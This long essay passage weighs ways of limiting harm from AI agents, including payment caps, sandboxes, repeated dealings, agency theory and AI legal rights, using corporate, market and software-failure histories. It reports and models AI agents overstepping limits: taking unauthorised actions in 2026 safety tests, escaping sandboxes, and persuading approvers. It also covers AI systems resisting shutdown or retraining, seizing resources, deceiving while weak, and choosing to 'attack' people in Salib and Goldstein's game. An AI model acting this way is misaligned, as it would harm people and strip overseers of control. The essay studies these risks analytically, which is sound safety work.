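Suppose that the office manager with the 3,000 invoices now wants an AI agent to pay them as well as file them, and has two to choose from. The first makes a bad payment once in 100 invoices, but the bank will not let it send more than $200 per invoice. The second makes a bad payment only once in 100,000 invoices, but it has full access to an account holding $5 million. If every failure costs as much as it can, the expected loss per invoice is the chance of a failure multiplied by that cost:

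First agent: 1/100 × $200 = $2

Second agent: 1/100,000 × $5,000,000 = $50

The second agent is 1,000 times more reliable than the first, but its expected loss is 25 times higher. Assuming that every failure costs the maximum puts the second agent at a disadvantage. If only one in 100 of its failures emptied the account and the others cost $200, its expected loss would drop to about 50 cents, and it would be the better choice. But to be sure of that proportion, the manager would have to know a good deal about how the agent fails.

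The limit also reduces the evidence she needs. On the harsh assumption, the second agent must fail no more than once in 2.5 million invoices to match the first agent's $2. By the 3/n rule, she would have to see it pay 7.5 million invoices without a failure to be confident of that. For the first agent, 300 invoices would be enough. If she is badly wrong about the first agent and it fails every time, she loses $200 per invoice and soon notices.

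An average loss also doesn't show the risk of ruin. A company can absorb a $200 loss many times but may not survive a single $5 million loss, so it has reason to avoid the second agent even if the two agents' expected losses are equal.

A limit has to cover the right quantity, however. If the company runs 10,000 copies of the first agent and they all misread the same new invoice format, together they can lose $2 million in an afternoon while each stays within its limit. The payment limit also doesn't stop an agent from emailing customers' bank details to a stranger, which nobody can undo. Whoever sets the limits has to anticipate how the agent could do harm, which is fairly easy for an ox but much harder for an agent that can do many kinds of office work.

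### Katja Grace's argument about corporations

Corporations look like a counterexample to all this, because some of them are very powerful and people live with them anyway. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used them to challenge the usual argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. She sets out that argument in three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable person, are likely to pursue goals.
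2. Their goals will probably be so bad that achieving them would leave a future about as worthless to people as an empty universe.
3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future, either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power.

Grace then applies the same argument to corporations. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give one exactly the goals that humanity would choose, and a firm that cared only about revenue might serve people well until it had enough influence to harm them. Corporations can also do far more thinking than any individual, so they should gain power and resources. The same three steps would therefore imply that corporations are about to destroy humanity. Grace accepts that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but people don't generally consider those problems a threat to human survival. She concludes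 that the argument proves too much, because it reaches the same conclusion about corporations as about AI.

She expects readers to object that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to take over. She replies that any of these may be true, but the argument about AI must then name the feature and show that AI lacks it. This is reasonable, and an argument that we can trust AI because we trust familiar cases must likewise name the feature that limits harm in those cases and show that AI has it.

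Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. She thinks the danger depends on how capable AI systems are in total and how much of their work serves their own goals. If all AI systems together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world, but if they matched a million human civilisations, they probably could.

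### What keeps corporations in check

The most direct reply to Grace is that corporations have no clear way to outgrow humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one person in 4,000 worldwide. Those people only partly share the company's aims, and coordinating them takes substantial resources. AI developers, by contrast, keep building more capable systems, so even if the first superhuman system could not overpower humanity, a later one might.

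Grace's defenders can answer that humanity's strength also grows. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could defeat the same opponent with far fewer. Yet no single modern soldier can seize a country, because other people have modern weapons too. People may likewise use AI systems to keep other AI systems in check. This may not work if the systems cooperate against people, which is more likely if many are copies of one model.

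Companies also differ from advanced AI in how their abilities grow. They excel at work they can divide among many people, and no single engineer could design an airliner as well as Boeing. Strategy is harder to divide. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

Adding people does little to improve a company's best plan. Suppose the quality of people's strategic ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If ten people each suggest a plan, the best will score about 123 on average. With 100 people it will score about 138, and with 1,000 about 149, so each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller gain. This calculation favours the company because it assumes that colleagues think independently and that their boss can recognise the best plan. An AI developer isn't limited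 in this way, because it can build a better planner.

Software can also act and expand faster than a company. A company can process many orders at once, but it cannot decide faster than its managers can think, which gives slow-moving governments a chance to respond. Software can act on a decision in milliseconds. A company that wants to double in size has to find and train new people, while a developer with enough computers can quickly start another thousand copies of a model.

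Every company deals with other companies and with governments, whose staff are as clever as its own and think just as fast. An AI system far ahead of all others would have no rivals of equal strength. Whether any system will get that far ahead is uncertain, and several developers now make models of similar ability.

A company's own staff also limit the harm it can do. Tobacco executives were willing to harm their customers, but they would have balked at a plan that killed their own families. An executive who orders a crime may also go to prison for it, while most of the profit goes to shareholders. An AI system can carry out its plans without staff, unless people deliberately give someone that role.

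Two of these differences, speed and copying, already apply to AI systems. The lack of equal rivals is a prediction, and the lack of staff who could refuse depends partly on which jobs companies choose to leave to people.

### Institutions with the same power

Another argument compares institutions with equally powerful AI systems. Congress has told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to pursue the vague goals of maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed can move markets all over the world. It has made serious mistakes, and American inflation passed 9 per cent in 2022, but it has generally pursued its goals within the law and without bizarre side effects. If a developer built an AI that could replace the Fed and behaved as well, many safety researchers would say the developer had solved the problem of controlling AI.

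On this view, institutions behave better than we should expect AI systems with equal capability and access to behave. It is right to hold power constant, since today's chatbots look safer than today's central banks partly because they control so little. But nobody has built an AI central bank, so low expectations of one are only a judgment and add little to the reasons for worry that people already had.

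Institutions are also harder to test and repair than AI in some ways. Nobody can copy the Fed and run the copy through a thousand staged crises, or adjust its habits the way training adjusts a model's weights. If the Fed behaves well mostly because its people understand "stable prices" as Congress does and because Congress can change the Fed's powers, an AI developer would have to supply substitutes for both.

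### A company with an army

The history of the East India Company is evidence against the claim that corporations are too weak to be dangerous. Elizabeth I chartered the Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who won it more territory to tax. By 1803 it had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian, and it went on to rule much of the subcontinent.

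During the Bengal famine of 1770, the East India Company kept collecting taxes from starving people. Estimates of the deaths range from about one million to ten million.

The Company's directors were no cleverer than the princes its armies defeated, and it grew because each conquest paid for the next. Under the right conditions, a company can therefore outgrow the states around it, at least in one region, without superhuman intelligence.

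Two of the checks described above eventually worked. The British state was a stronger rival, and Parliament began to restrict the Company in 1773, when the Company needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy. In 1857 most of the Indian soldiers in its Bengal army rebelled, and the Crown took over its territories the following year. That was 85 years after Parliament's first restrictions and more than a century after Plassey. These checks kept the Company from threatening humanity as a whole, but they did not protect the people of Bengal.

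Defenders of the comparison can fairly point out that the Company was exceptional, because its royal charters let it keep troops and make war. No government now gives an ordinary firm those powers, and companies are safer today largely because states took them back.

### Governments as the larger danger

The comparison should include governments as well as companies. If the largest risks from AI come from the most powerful systems, the largest risks from human organisations should come from the most powerful organisations, and no company is as powerful as the United States or China. On a second Earth where nobody had formed an organisation larger than a family, people might expect larger ones to make them richer but worry about disasters. If they asked us for advice, we would mislead them by describing only our experience with companies.

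Nine governments hold roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Governments have also caused enormous disasters without nuclear weapons, such as the famine in Maoist China.

Grace's argument relies on the fact that people do not generally regard corporations as a threat to human survival. Many do regard governments with nuclear weapons as one, which weakens her argument. But the record of governments is partly reassuring, since none has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. Neither fact is guaranteed to remain true, and new technology could change both.

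Corporations owe much of their good behaviour to governments that are strong enough to restrain them. If a company built a nuclear arsenal, the police or the army would soon intervene. Governments restrain one another less reliably, and no higher authority can disarm them. Whether a very powerful AI would be more like a company or a government in this respect depends on whether anyone could still overrule it.

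### The flash crash

Limits on software and markets can fail too. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was about 9 per cent below the previous day's close.

Regulators traced the trigger to an investment firm that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, agreements tied in this case to the future level of the stock market. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. As prices fell, other programs passed contracts rapidly back and forth. This pushed up the volume, so the selling program sold faster into a falling market. The program's only limit was tied to trading volume, whereas a minimum price would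 have stopped the sale.

The program that sold over $4 billion of futures contracts was only one cause of the crash. *Crash Cart* (Chilton 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the American futures regulator, describes a market already nervous about economic news from Europe and short of buyers. Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption from futures to shares within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a cent.

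The exchanges already had a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far, but it did not trigger because it applied to the market as a whole and required a fall of at least 10 per cent. The Chicago exchange where the futures traded paused them automatically for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The pause was too short for anyone to work out what was going wrong, but it helped by giving buyers time to return.

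*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for more "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind. From June 2010 the exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved 10 per cent within five minutes, and they later added price bands outside which a share cannot trade. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to 7 per cent. In March 2020 trading stopped four times under that rule, for 15 minutes each time.

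The new limits had side effects. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to tell what some funds were worth.

### Knight Capital

After the flash crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits. The broker Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had to comply by 2011. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August 2012.

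In the days before the failure, a technician had copied new trading code to only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused that function's old switch, which turned the function back on there. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had never retested the rest, so it kept buying and selling. From 212 small customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million.

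Knight had a limit that could have prevented most of this. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a maximum position of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. It relied on employees watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

The final position was more than 3,000 times the limit, and Knight lost about 7 per cent of the position's value. At the same rate, a position held to the $2 million limit would have lost about $140,000. No employee could have enforced the limit by hand, because at the average pace of the trades the account would have passed it in about a second.

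Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old function, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to malfunction too. The firm had written the code itself and the engineers could read all of it, but this didn't help them in the short time they had.

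The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Other investors got better or worse prices than they should have, but the market kept working. The failure of one firm was small enough for everyone else to bear, which also limited the harm, though Knight had not planned it.

### CrowdStrike

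A fault can spread widely when many customers depend on one supplier. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

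CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix many of the machines already affected. They crashed every time they started, so technicians had to repair them one by one, and the American airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days.

CrowdStrike tested new versions of its main program on small groups of customers first, but it sent this kind of file to everyone at once. It has since started releasing these files in stages too and given customers more control over when they receive them. Microsoft also began working with security companies to let their products run outside the operating system's kernel, because a fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

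The file that caused all this was a short list of data that could not plan or pursue anything. It did so much damage because it had access to the core of millions of computers.

### Limiting power instead of capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their approach to AI risk on this distinction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argue that it matters more than intelligence. They describe the feared loss of control as two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power then leads to loss of control. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they want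 to keep capable systems from becoming powerful.

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* supports the distinction, arguing that real power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and much less from clever scheming. The East India Company fits this description, since its power depended on its charters, its tax rights and the obedience of its soldiers.

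Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come largely from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. A fail-safe puts a system into a harmless state when something goes wrong. They also recommend circuit breakers and designs that let people reverse an agent's actions. They do not want a person to approve every step, because they expect the reviewer would either approve everything without looking or lose out to a less careful competitor.

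Limits on harm suit an agent whose concepts are unfamiliar. If a bank refuses any payment above $200, the limit holds however the agent understands "invoice". Of the safeguards used with animals, institutions and software, limiting power is probably the best, because it requires the least knowledge of how the agent works inside.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case, however, depends on their forecast that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. They say that control is much more tractable if this is right. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes this. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies, and holds that controlling it will take technical breakthroughs. If the reply is right, limits that work on today's systems may not work on later ones.

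Narayanan and Kapoor also expect developers to earn wider access for their systems step by step. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would fail in a minor job long before anyone gave it a major one. Gradual access works well against clumsy misunderstandings, but less well against a system that behaves properly only while it has little power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it, partly with the help of AI.

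They concede that one company's AI might become so widespread that its failure would be catastrophic, for example if one agent controlled almost every consumer device. They propose preventing such concentration. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that the concern is realistic, and that one supplier's mistake can ground aircraft even if the supplier has no monopoly.

### The pressure to give agents more access

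Limits on an agent protect people only while they stay in place, and people have reasons to relax them when the agent is useful. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers warned in 2024 that companies, governments and armies might have to cut back on human checks of AI decisions or lose to competitors that did. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call letting AI complete large tasks from beginning to end an "ever-present temptation", although they think the added safety risks will discourage it.

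Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* disagrees with the warning but gives a good example of the problem. While testing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the writer had to approve potentially harmful commands, and often did not understand what the agent was trying to do or why. The requests soon became annoying, so he gave the agent blanket permission for many common commands.

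His answer is to restrict where an agent can act and let it work freely inside that space. The agent could open only the files in one folder, so most of his approvals did little harm. Other programming agents run in a sandbox, a separate computing environment that protects everything outside it. Restricting an agent can be easier than restricting an employee, who needs many kinds of access during a week. A company can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires. People can then examine the work, test it, and release it to 1 per cent of users before the rest.

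He adds that competition will not eliminate review where decisions take effect slowly. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes two years, a month spent checking the plans adds little delay. Banks and drug companies already accept slower work in exchange for fewer disasters, partly because the people who sign off on bad decisions suffer for them. This reply is convincing for factories and medicines but weaker where customers pay for speed, as in share trading or defence against hackers. Knight's staff, for example, had only 45 minutes to respond.

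A reader of the article objected that a sandbox works only if the agent cannot escape, and that approval works only if the agent cannot persuade people to approve bad plans. In August 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) and *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that agents being tested by Britain's AI Security Institute had taken unauthorised actions that reached real people and organisations.

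Limits are still useful, because people can repair a sandbox as they repaired the rules for trading halts, and testing is the right time to find its faults. But exchanges and software companies could repair their limits because they survived the first failure, so repairing limits after they fail is safe only while an agent's access is small enough that its first escape is survivable.

The limit also has to be outside the agent's control. The $200 limit in the invoice example works because the bank enforces it and the agent cannot change it. If the bank later uses the same model to maintain its payment software, the limit will depend partly on whoever reviews the model's changes.

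## Repeated dealings and the incentive to cooperate

A bank can hold an agent to a payment limit because the bank controls the payments. People also deal safely with parties they cannot control, such as foreign merchants and independent firms, partly because both sides want to deal again.

In the fifth century BC, the Greek historian Herodotus described how Carthaginian merchants traded on the African coast beyond Gibraltar without meeting their customers. They laid their goods on the beach, returned to their ships and made smoke as a signal. The local people came down, put gold beside the goods and withdrew. If the merchants thought the gold was enough, they took it and sailed away. If not, they went back on board and waited for more. According to Herodotus, neither side cheated. Historians doubt some of this, but the story shows that such trade requires each side to recognise a fair exchange,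 but not to know why the other wants the goods.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose merchants and villagers swap closed bags, and neither side can open a bag until the other has gone. Each side can leave a full bag or an empty one. The table lists their gains, with the merchants' first.

| | Villagers leave a full bag | Villagers leave an empty bag |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants leave a full bag | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
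| Merchants leave an empty bag | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The merchants gain more by leaving an empty bag whether the villagers leave a full one (5 instead of 3) or an empty one (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for the villagers. If they meet only once and care only about these gains, both leave empty bags and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both left full bags. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. They write T for the payoff from cheating a partner who cooperates (here 5), R for mutual cooperation (3) and P for mutual cheating (1).

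Now suppose that the merchants return every year. Each side leaves full bags until the other leaves an empty one, and then leaves empty bags for ever. Let δ be the weight a side gives to next year's gain compared with this year's. It is lower if the side is impatient or doubts that there will be another meeting. Cooperating every year is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A side that cheats gets T this year and P in every later year, which is worth

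T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

For the merchants and villagers, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If δ is 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and cheating is worth 6.5. If δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating is worth about 5.7, so the trade breaks down.

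The weight needed rises quickly with the size of the temptation. The next table keeps R at 3 and P at 1. Its last column gives the average number of meetings the parties must expect if they are perfectly patient, so that δ is the chance of another meeting.

| Payoff from cheating once (T) | Weight needed on the next meeting | Average number of meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 5 |
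| 101 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 1,001 | 0.998 | 500 |

The more a partner can steal, the longer the relationship must be for it to behave well. Repeated dealings therefore work best when there is also a limit on what the partner can take.

The argument fails if both sides know which meeting will be the last. Suppose they know the merchants will come exactly ten times. Neither side has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth year. Since both will cheat then whatever happens, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth year either, and so on back to the first. Real people often cooperate in the early rounds anyway, but usually stop near the end. Even without a known end, repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to leave empty bags, its best reply is still to leave empty bags.

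Parties who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without sharing most of their concepts, but they must agree on what counts as cheating. If the villagers think damp salt is spoiled and the merchants think it is fine, an honest delivery will look like cheating to the villagers. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament in which submitted programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The winner, "tit for tat", cooperated first and then copied its partner's last move. But if one of two tit-for-tat players mistakes a single cooperative move for cheating, they take turns cheating each other and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A more forgiving rule recovers from such mistakes but lets some real cheating pass.

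Repetition also doesn't help with a harm that the partner doesn't recognise as one. An AI agent that wanted its client's future business would have a reason not to steal from her, but no reason to avoid a mistake that it couldn't see because of how it grouped cases.

### A name as an asset

Many customers deal with a firm only once, so they cannot punish it themselves if it cheats them. In 1990 the economist David Kreps explained how a firm's name can take the place of repeated dealings. New customers look at how the firm treated earlier ones and stay away if it cheated them.

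Suppose that a garage earns $100 from an honest repair, $150 from a needless one, and nothing once customers avoid it. By the formula, honesty pays if the weight on the next job is at least (150 − 100)/(150 − 0), or one third. Being able to sell the business can solve the problem of the last meeting, which would otherwise return when the owner retires. If he can sell it for $300,000 more than its tools and building are worth, because people trust its name, then cheating customers in his final week could cost him that premium.

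Kreps also considered cases that a firm and its customer did not foresee when they made their agreement. The customer then has to rely on the firm to treat her fairly, and later customers have to be able to tell whether it did. Kreps argued that firms therefore adopt simple principles and follow them even where they fit badly. A shop that accepts every return will sometimes lose money on a dishonest customer, but anyone can see whether it keeps its promise. So reputation also depends on a simple rule that both sides understand, even if they have little else in common.

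The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows both the strength and a limit of this incentive. Andersen had about 85,000 employees and annual revenue of more than $9 billion when its client Enron, an energy company whose accounts it had approved, went bankrupt in 2001. Clients left in large numbers, and a court convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, so indulging it made no sense for the firm as a whole, but it made more sense for the partners in Houston, whose careers depended on that one client. A reputation restrains only those who would lose by damaging it, and only if people find out what they did, which took decades in the case of the cigarette makers.

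### Rewards without strategy

A dog can learn to sit for treats without reasoning about future ones, so training it need not be a repeated bargain, though it resembles one. Each treat makes the dog more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, which is why trainers give the treat within a second or two. If the treat comes an hour late, the dog will not connect it with sitting. A merchant can respond to the prospect of losing next year's trade, but a dog will not foresee that its owner plans to give up treats next month, so the plan does not affect whether it obeys today.

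This makes the dog safer in one respect, since it doesn't look for the moment when cheating would pay off. It also means that successful reward training is no evidence that bargaining works between parties with different concepts. Reinforcement learning works on an AI model in much the same way. The model doesn't collect its scores, so it can't lose them by misbehaving later.

### Agency rents

Employers and clients mostly deal with people who can plan ahead, and economists have a large body of theory about these dealings. In this theory, a principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests differ from the principal's, and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. An agency rent is what the agent gains, beyond the pay needed to get the task done, because the principal cannot fully observe or replace the agent.

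A gold mine in Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, can show where the rent comes from. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. The chance of a good find is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if he doesn't, and the owner sees only the gold. Suppose that hard work costs the miner about $33 in effort. With a fixed wage he has no reason to make the effort, and the owner expects $1,000 of gold. If the owner instead pays $100 for each good find and nothing otherwise, hard work just becomes worthwhile:

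Working hard: 2/3 × $100 − $33 ≈ $33

Shirking: 1/3 × $100 ≈ $33

The owner now expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus. If she could watch the miner, she could pay him $33 for his effort and keep about $1,467. The difference of roughly $33 is the miner's agency rent. She could recover it by charging him $33 for the job, but only if he had the money.

Rents can also support cooperation. A miner who earns more than the least he would accept for the work has something to lose if the owner dismisses him. In 1984 Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz built a theory of wages on this idea, in which firms pay more than they need to attract workers, so that the workers will fear dismissal.

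Rauba and colleagues argue that developers should use this theory when one AI agent delegates work to others. The supervising agent doesn't see everything its subordinates have read and can't interpret their weights, and they may reveal only some of their reasoning. The theory suggests remedies such as closer monitoring, payment by results, and tests that reveal what kind of agent one has. Monitoring and testing are easy to apply to AI. Payment by results works only if the agent wants the payment, and it is unclear what payment current models would want.

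### Do cleverer agents cause more trouble?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people could gradually lose control. He argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue measurable goals, such as profit or few complaints, than the things people care about. Companies run by AI might raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Some systems would also come to seek influence, and could one day seize resources or resist shutdown in so many places at once that people could not recover.

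The economist Robin Hanson objected in the Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's scenario does not fit what economists know about agents. He thinks it plausible that rents and failures grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so that if agents produce twice as much, people gain and lose about twice as much. As Hanson read it, Christiano's scenario requires the losses to grow so much faster than the value that people end up far worse off than they would be without the agents.

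Hanson lists things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information and actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. Research has not found that smarter agents are worse when everything else is equal. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents those agents earn are usually modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and doubts that the child would do better with stupider ones.

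Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four, and his chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, built up one of the largest private fortunes in Europe. But Mazarin also defeated a series of revolts and left the king a strong state, so the fortune was an enormous agency rent taken by a minister who did his job well. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, an able administrator, took charge as Protector and within three months was king himself. Edward and his younger brother disappeared. The two men acted differently less because of how clever they were than because Richard had a claim to the throne, and so could take it, while Mazarin had none.

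Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in detail and asked Christiano what he had meant. Christiano thought ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario, since AI systems could accumulate them until they had more influence over the future than people did. Economists' models measure how much an agent gains from a job, but not what it does with the money afterwards. For example, a model of a bodyguard's pay would not include the harm if he used his savings to buy a gun and shoot his employer.

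Carlier and Davidson also doubted that the models apply to agents much cleverer than their principals. Despite a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. A perfectly rational agent in these models usually faces a perfectly rational principal, who knows every action the agent could take. The models therefore leave out cases like Stuart Russell's example of an AI that reduces the acidity of the oceans through a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, where the danger is that nobody thought of that action. The results also depend heavily on details such as how effort affects output, so Carlier and Davidson would not apply them to an unfamiliar case. They still think new models could help to estimate AI rents. Harder tasks would probably raise these rents, and competition among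 easily copied agents might lower them.

Hanson replied that he had put the burden of argument on people who believe AI is radically different from the agents economists have studied, and had never called the research strong evidence against Christiano. He added that critics can accuse any theory of relying on unproven assumptions. Real employers are also unaware of a great deal, he argued, and if models that leave this out failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to build others.

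Hanson is right that cleverness alone doesn't make an agent more dangerous, and that people have long employed experts who know more than they do. But his list of factors also suggests how cleverness could matter. A more capable AI would probably be better at hiding its actions, and copies of one model might coordinate more easily than human employees. Hanson's claim excludes these effects because it assumes everything else is equal. Copies are also easy to replace, which by the same list should make them easier to manage, so the net effect is uncertain.

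### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply game theory to AI systems. They assume that these systems pursue goals that differ from people's, can anticipate what people will do, and have moderate power.

An AI system is legally its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goal will want to shut it down or retrain it, and an AI that expects this has a reason to act first. Each side has two options, which Salib and Goldstein call "attack" and "ignore". For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. For the AI, it means permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. Half-measures invite retaliation, so each side attacks with full force if it attacks at all. The AI's payoff comes first in the table.

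| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These payoffs are the merchants' multiplied by a thousand, but a successful attack ends the game. The victim cannot retaliate by leaving an empty bag the next year, so repeated dealings give no protection.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects the worst. A right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs happen to fall in the right range. People would have to leave the AI more than the 1,000 it gets from open conflict, while keeping more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Those shares add up to more than 4,000, so this is possible when a one-sided attack yields 5,000 in total, but not when it yields 3,999. The AI might also suspect that people would withdraw the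 right as soon as it became burdensome.

They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. A court could enforce that contract, but it could not enforce a promise not to go to war, because the winner would control the court. The right to property stops the AI's owner from seizing what the AI has earned, and the right to sue stops others from extracting better terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

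Each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades the total exceeds the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower weight that people give to later gains, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the discounting is slight. If δ is the weight on the next trade relative to the current one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000. The numbers are only illustrative, and with thousands of trades a day δ could be very close to 1. But if either side saw a substantial chance that trade would soon stop, perhaps because a new law might cancel the AI's rights, attacking could still bring more than trading.

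Even with a long future, each side will cooperate only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 in total. If one side thinks the other will attack with probability q, trading is worth 6,000(1 − q) and attacking is worth 5,000(1 − q) + 1,000q. Trading is better only if q is below 50 per cent, or below about 9 per cent if trade is worth 5,100. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains a stable outcome, and want people to grant the rights early, before AI is dangerous, as a sign that they intend to cooperate.

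### Three levels of power

The proposal is meant for AI systems of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein define low-power systems as those that people can reliably control, whatever the systems' goals, and place today's AI among them. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity, and rights would give them no reason to hold back. Moderate-power systems have roughly human abilities, though they may be well above or below human level. They have some chance of winning a conflict but would run a real risk by starting one.

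The most obvious objection is that people might soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with the principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but it is cheaper for her to pay an accountant $300 than to give up $500 of legal work. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its computers, if it was short of chips and had more valuable uses for those chips. This depends on what the AI is short of, because people need energy to live but don't need AI chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the supply and let people starve.

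Comparative advantage shows that trading with people can be better than doing without their work, but not that it is better than taking what they own. To argue that it is, Salib and Goldstein rely on the fact that war destroys resources. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 per cent, and both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. If an AI instead had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 72 per cent from war and people 8 per cent, so both would still prefer a peaceful division that left people with between 8 and 28 per cent.

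Carlier and Davidson had doubted that repeated dealings would restrain an AI that the police and the army could not. Instead of cooperating with people, such an AI could copy itself to do the work, force people to do it, or cooperate with other AI systems. Salib and Goldstein agree about this extreme case but think it is much further away. They compare trade between unequal partners to the way small cleaner fish swim safely into the mouths of larger fish to eat the debris there. The larger fish could swallow the cleaner but gains more from its service, though only as long as it has no easier way to clean its teeth.

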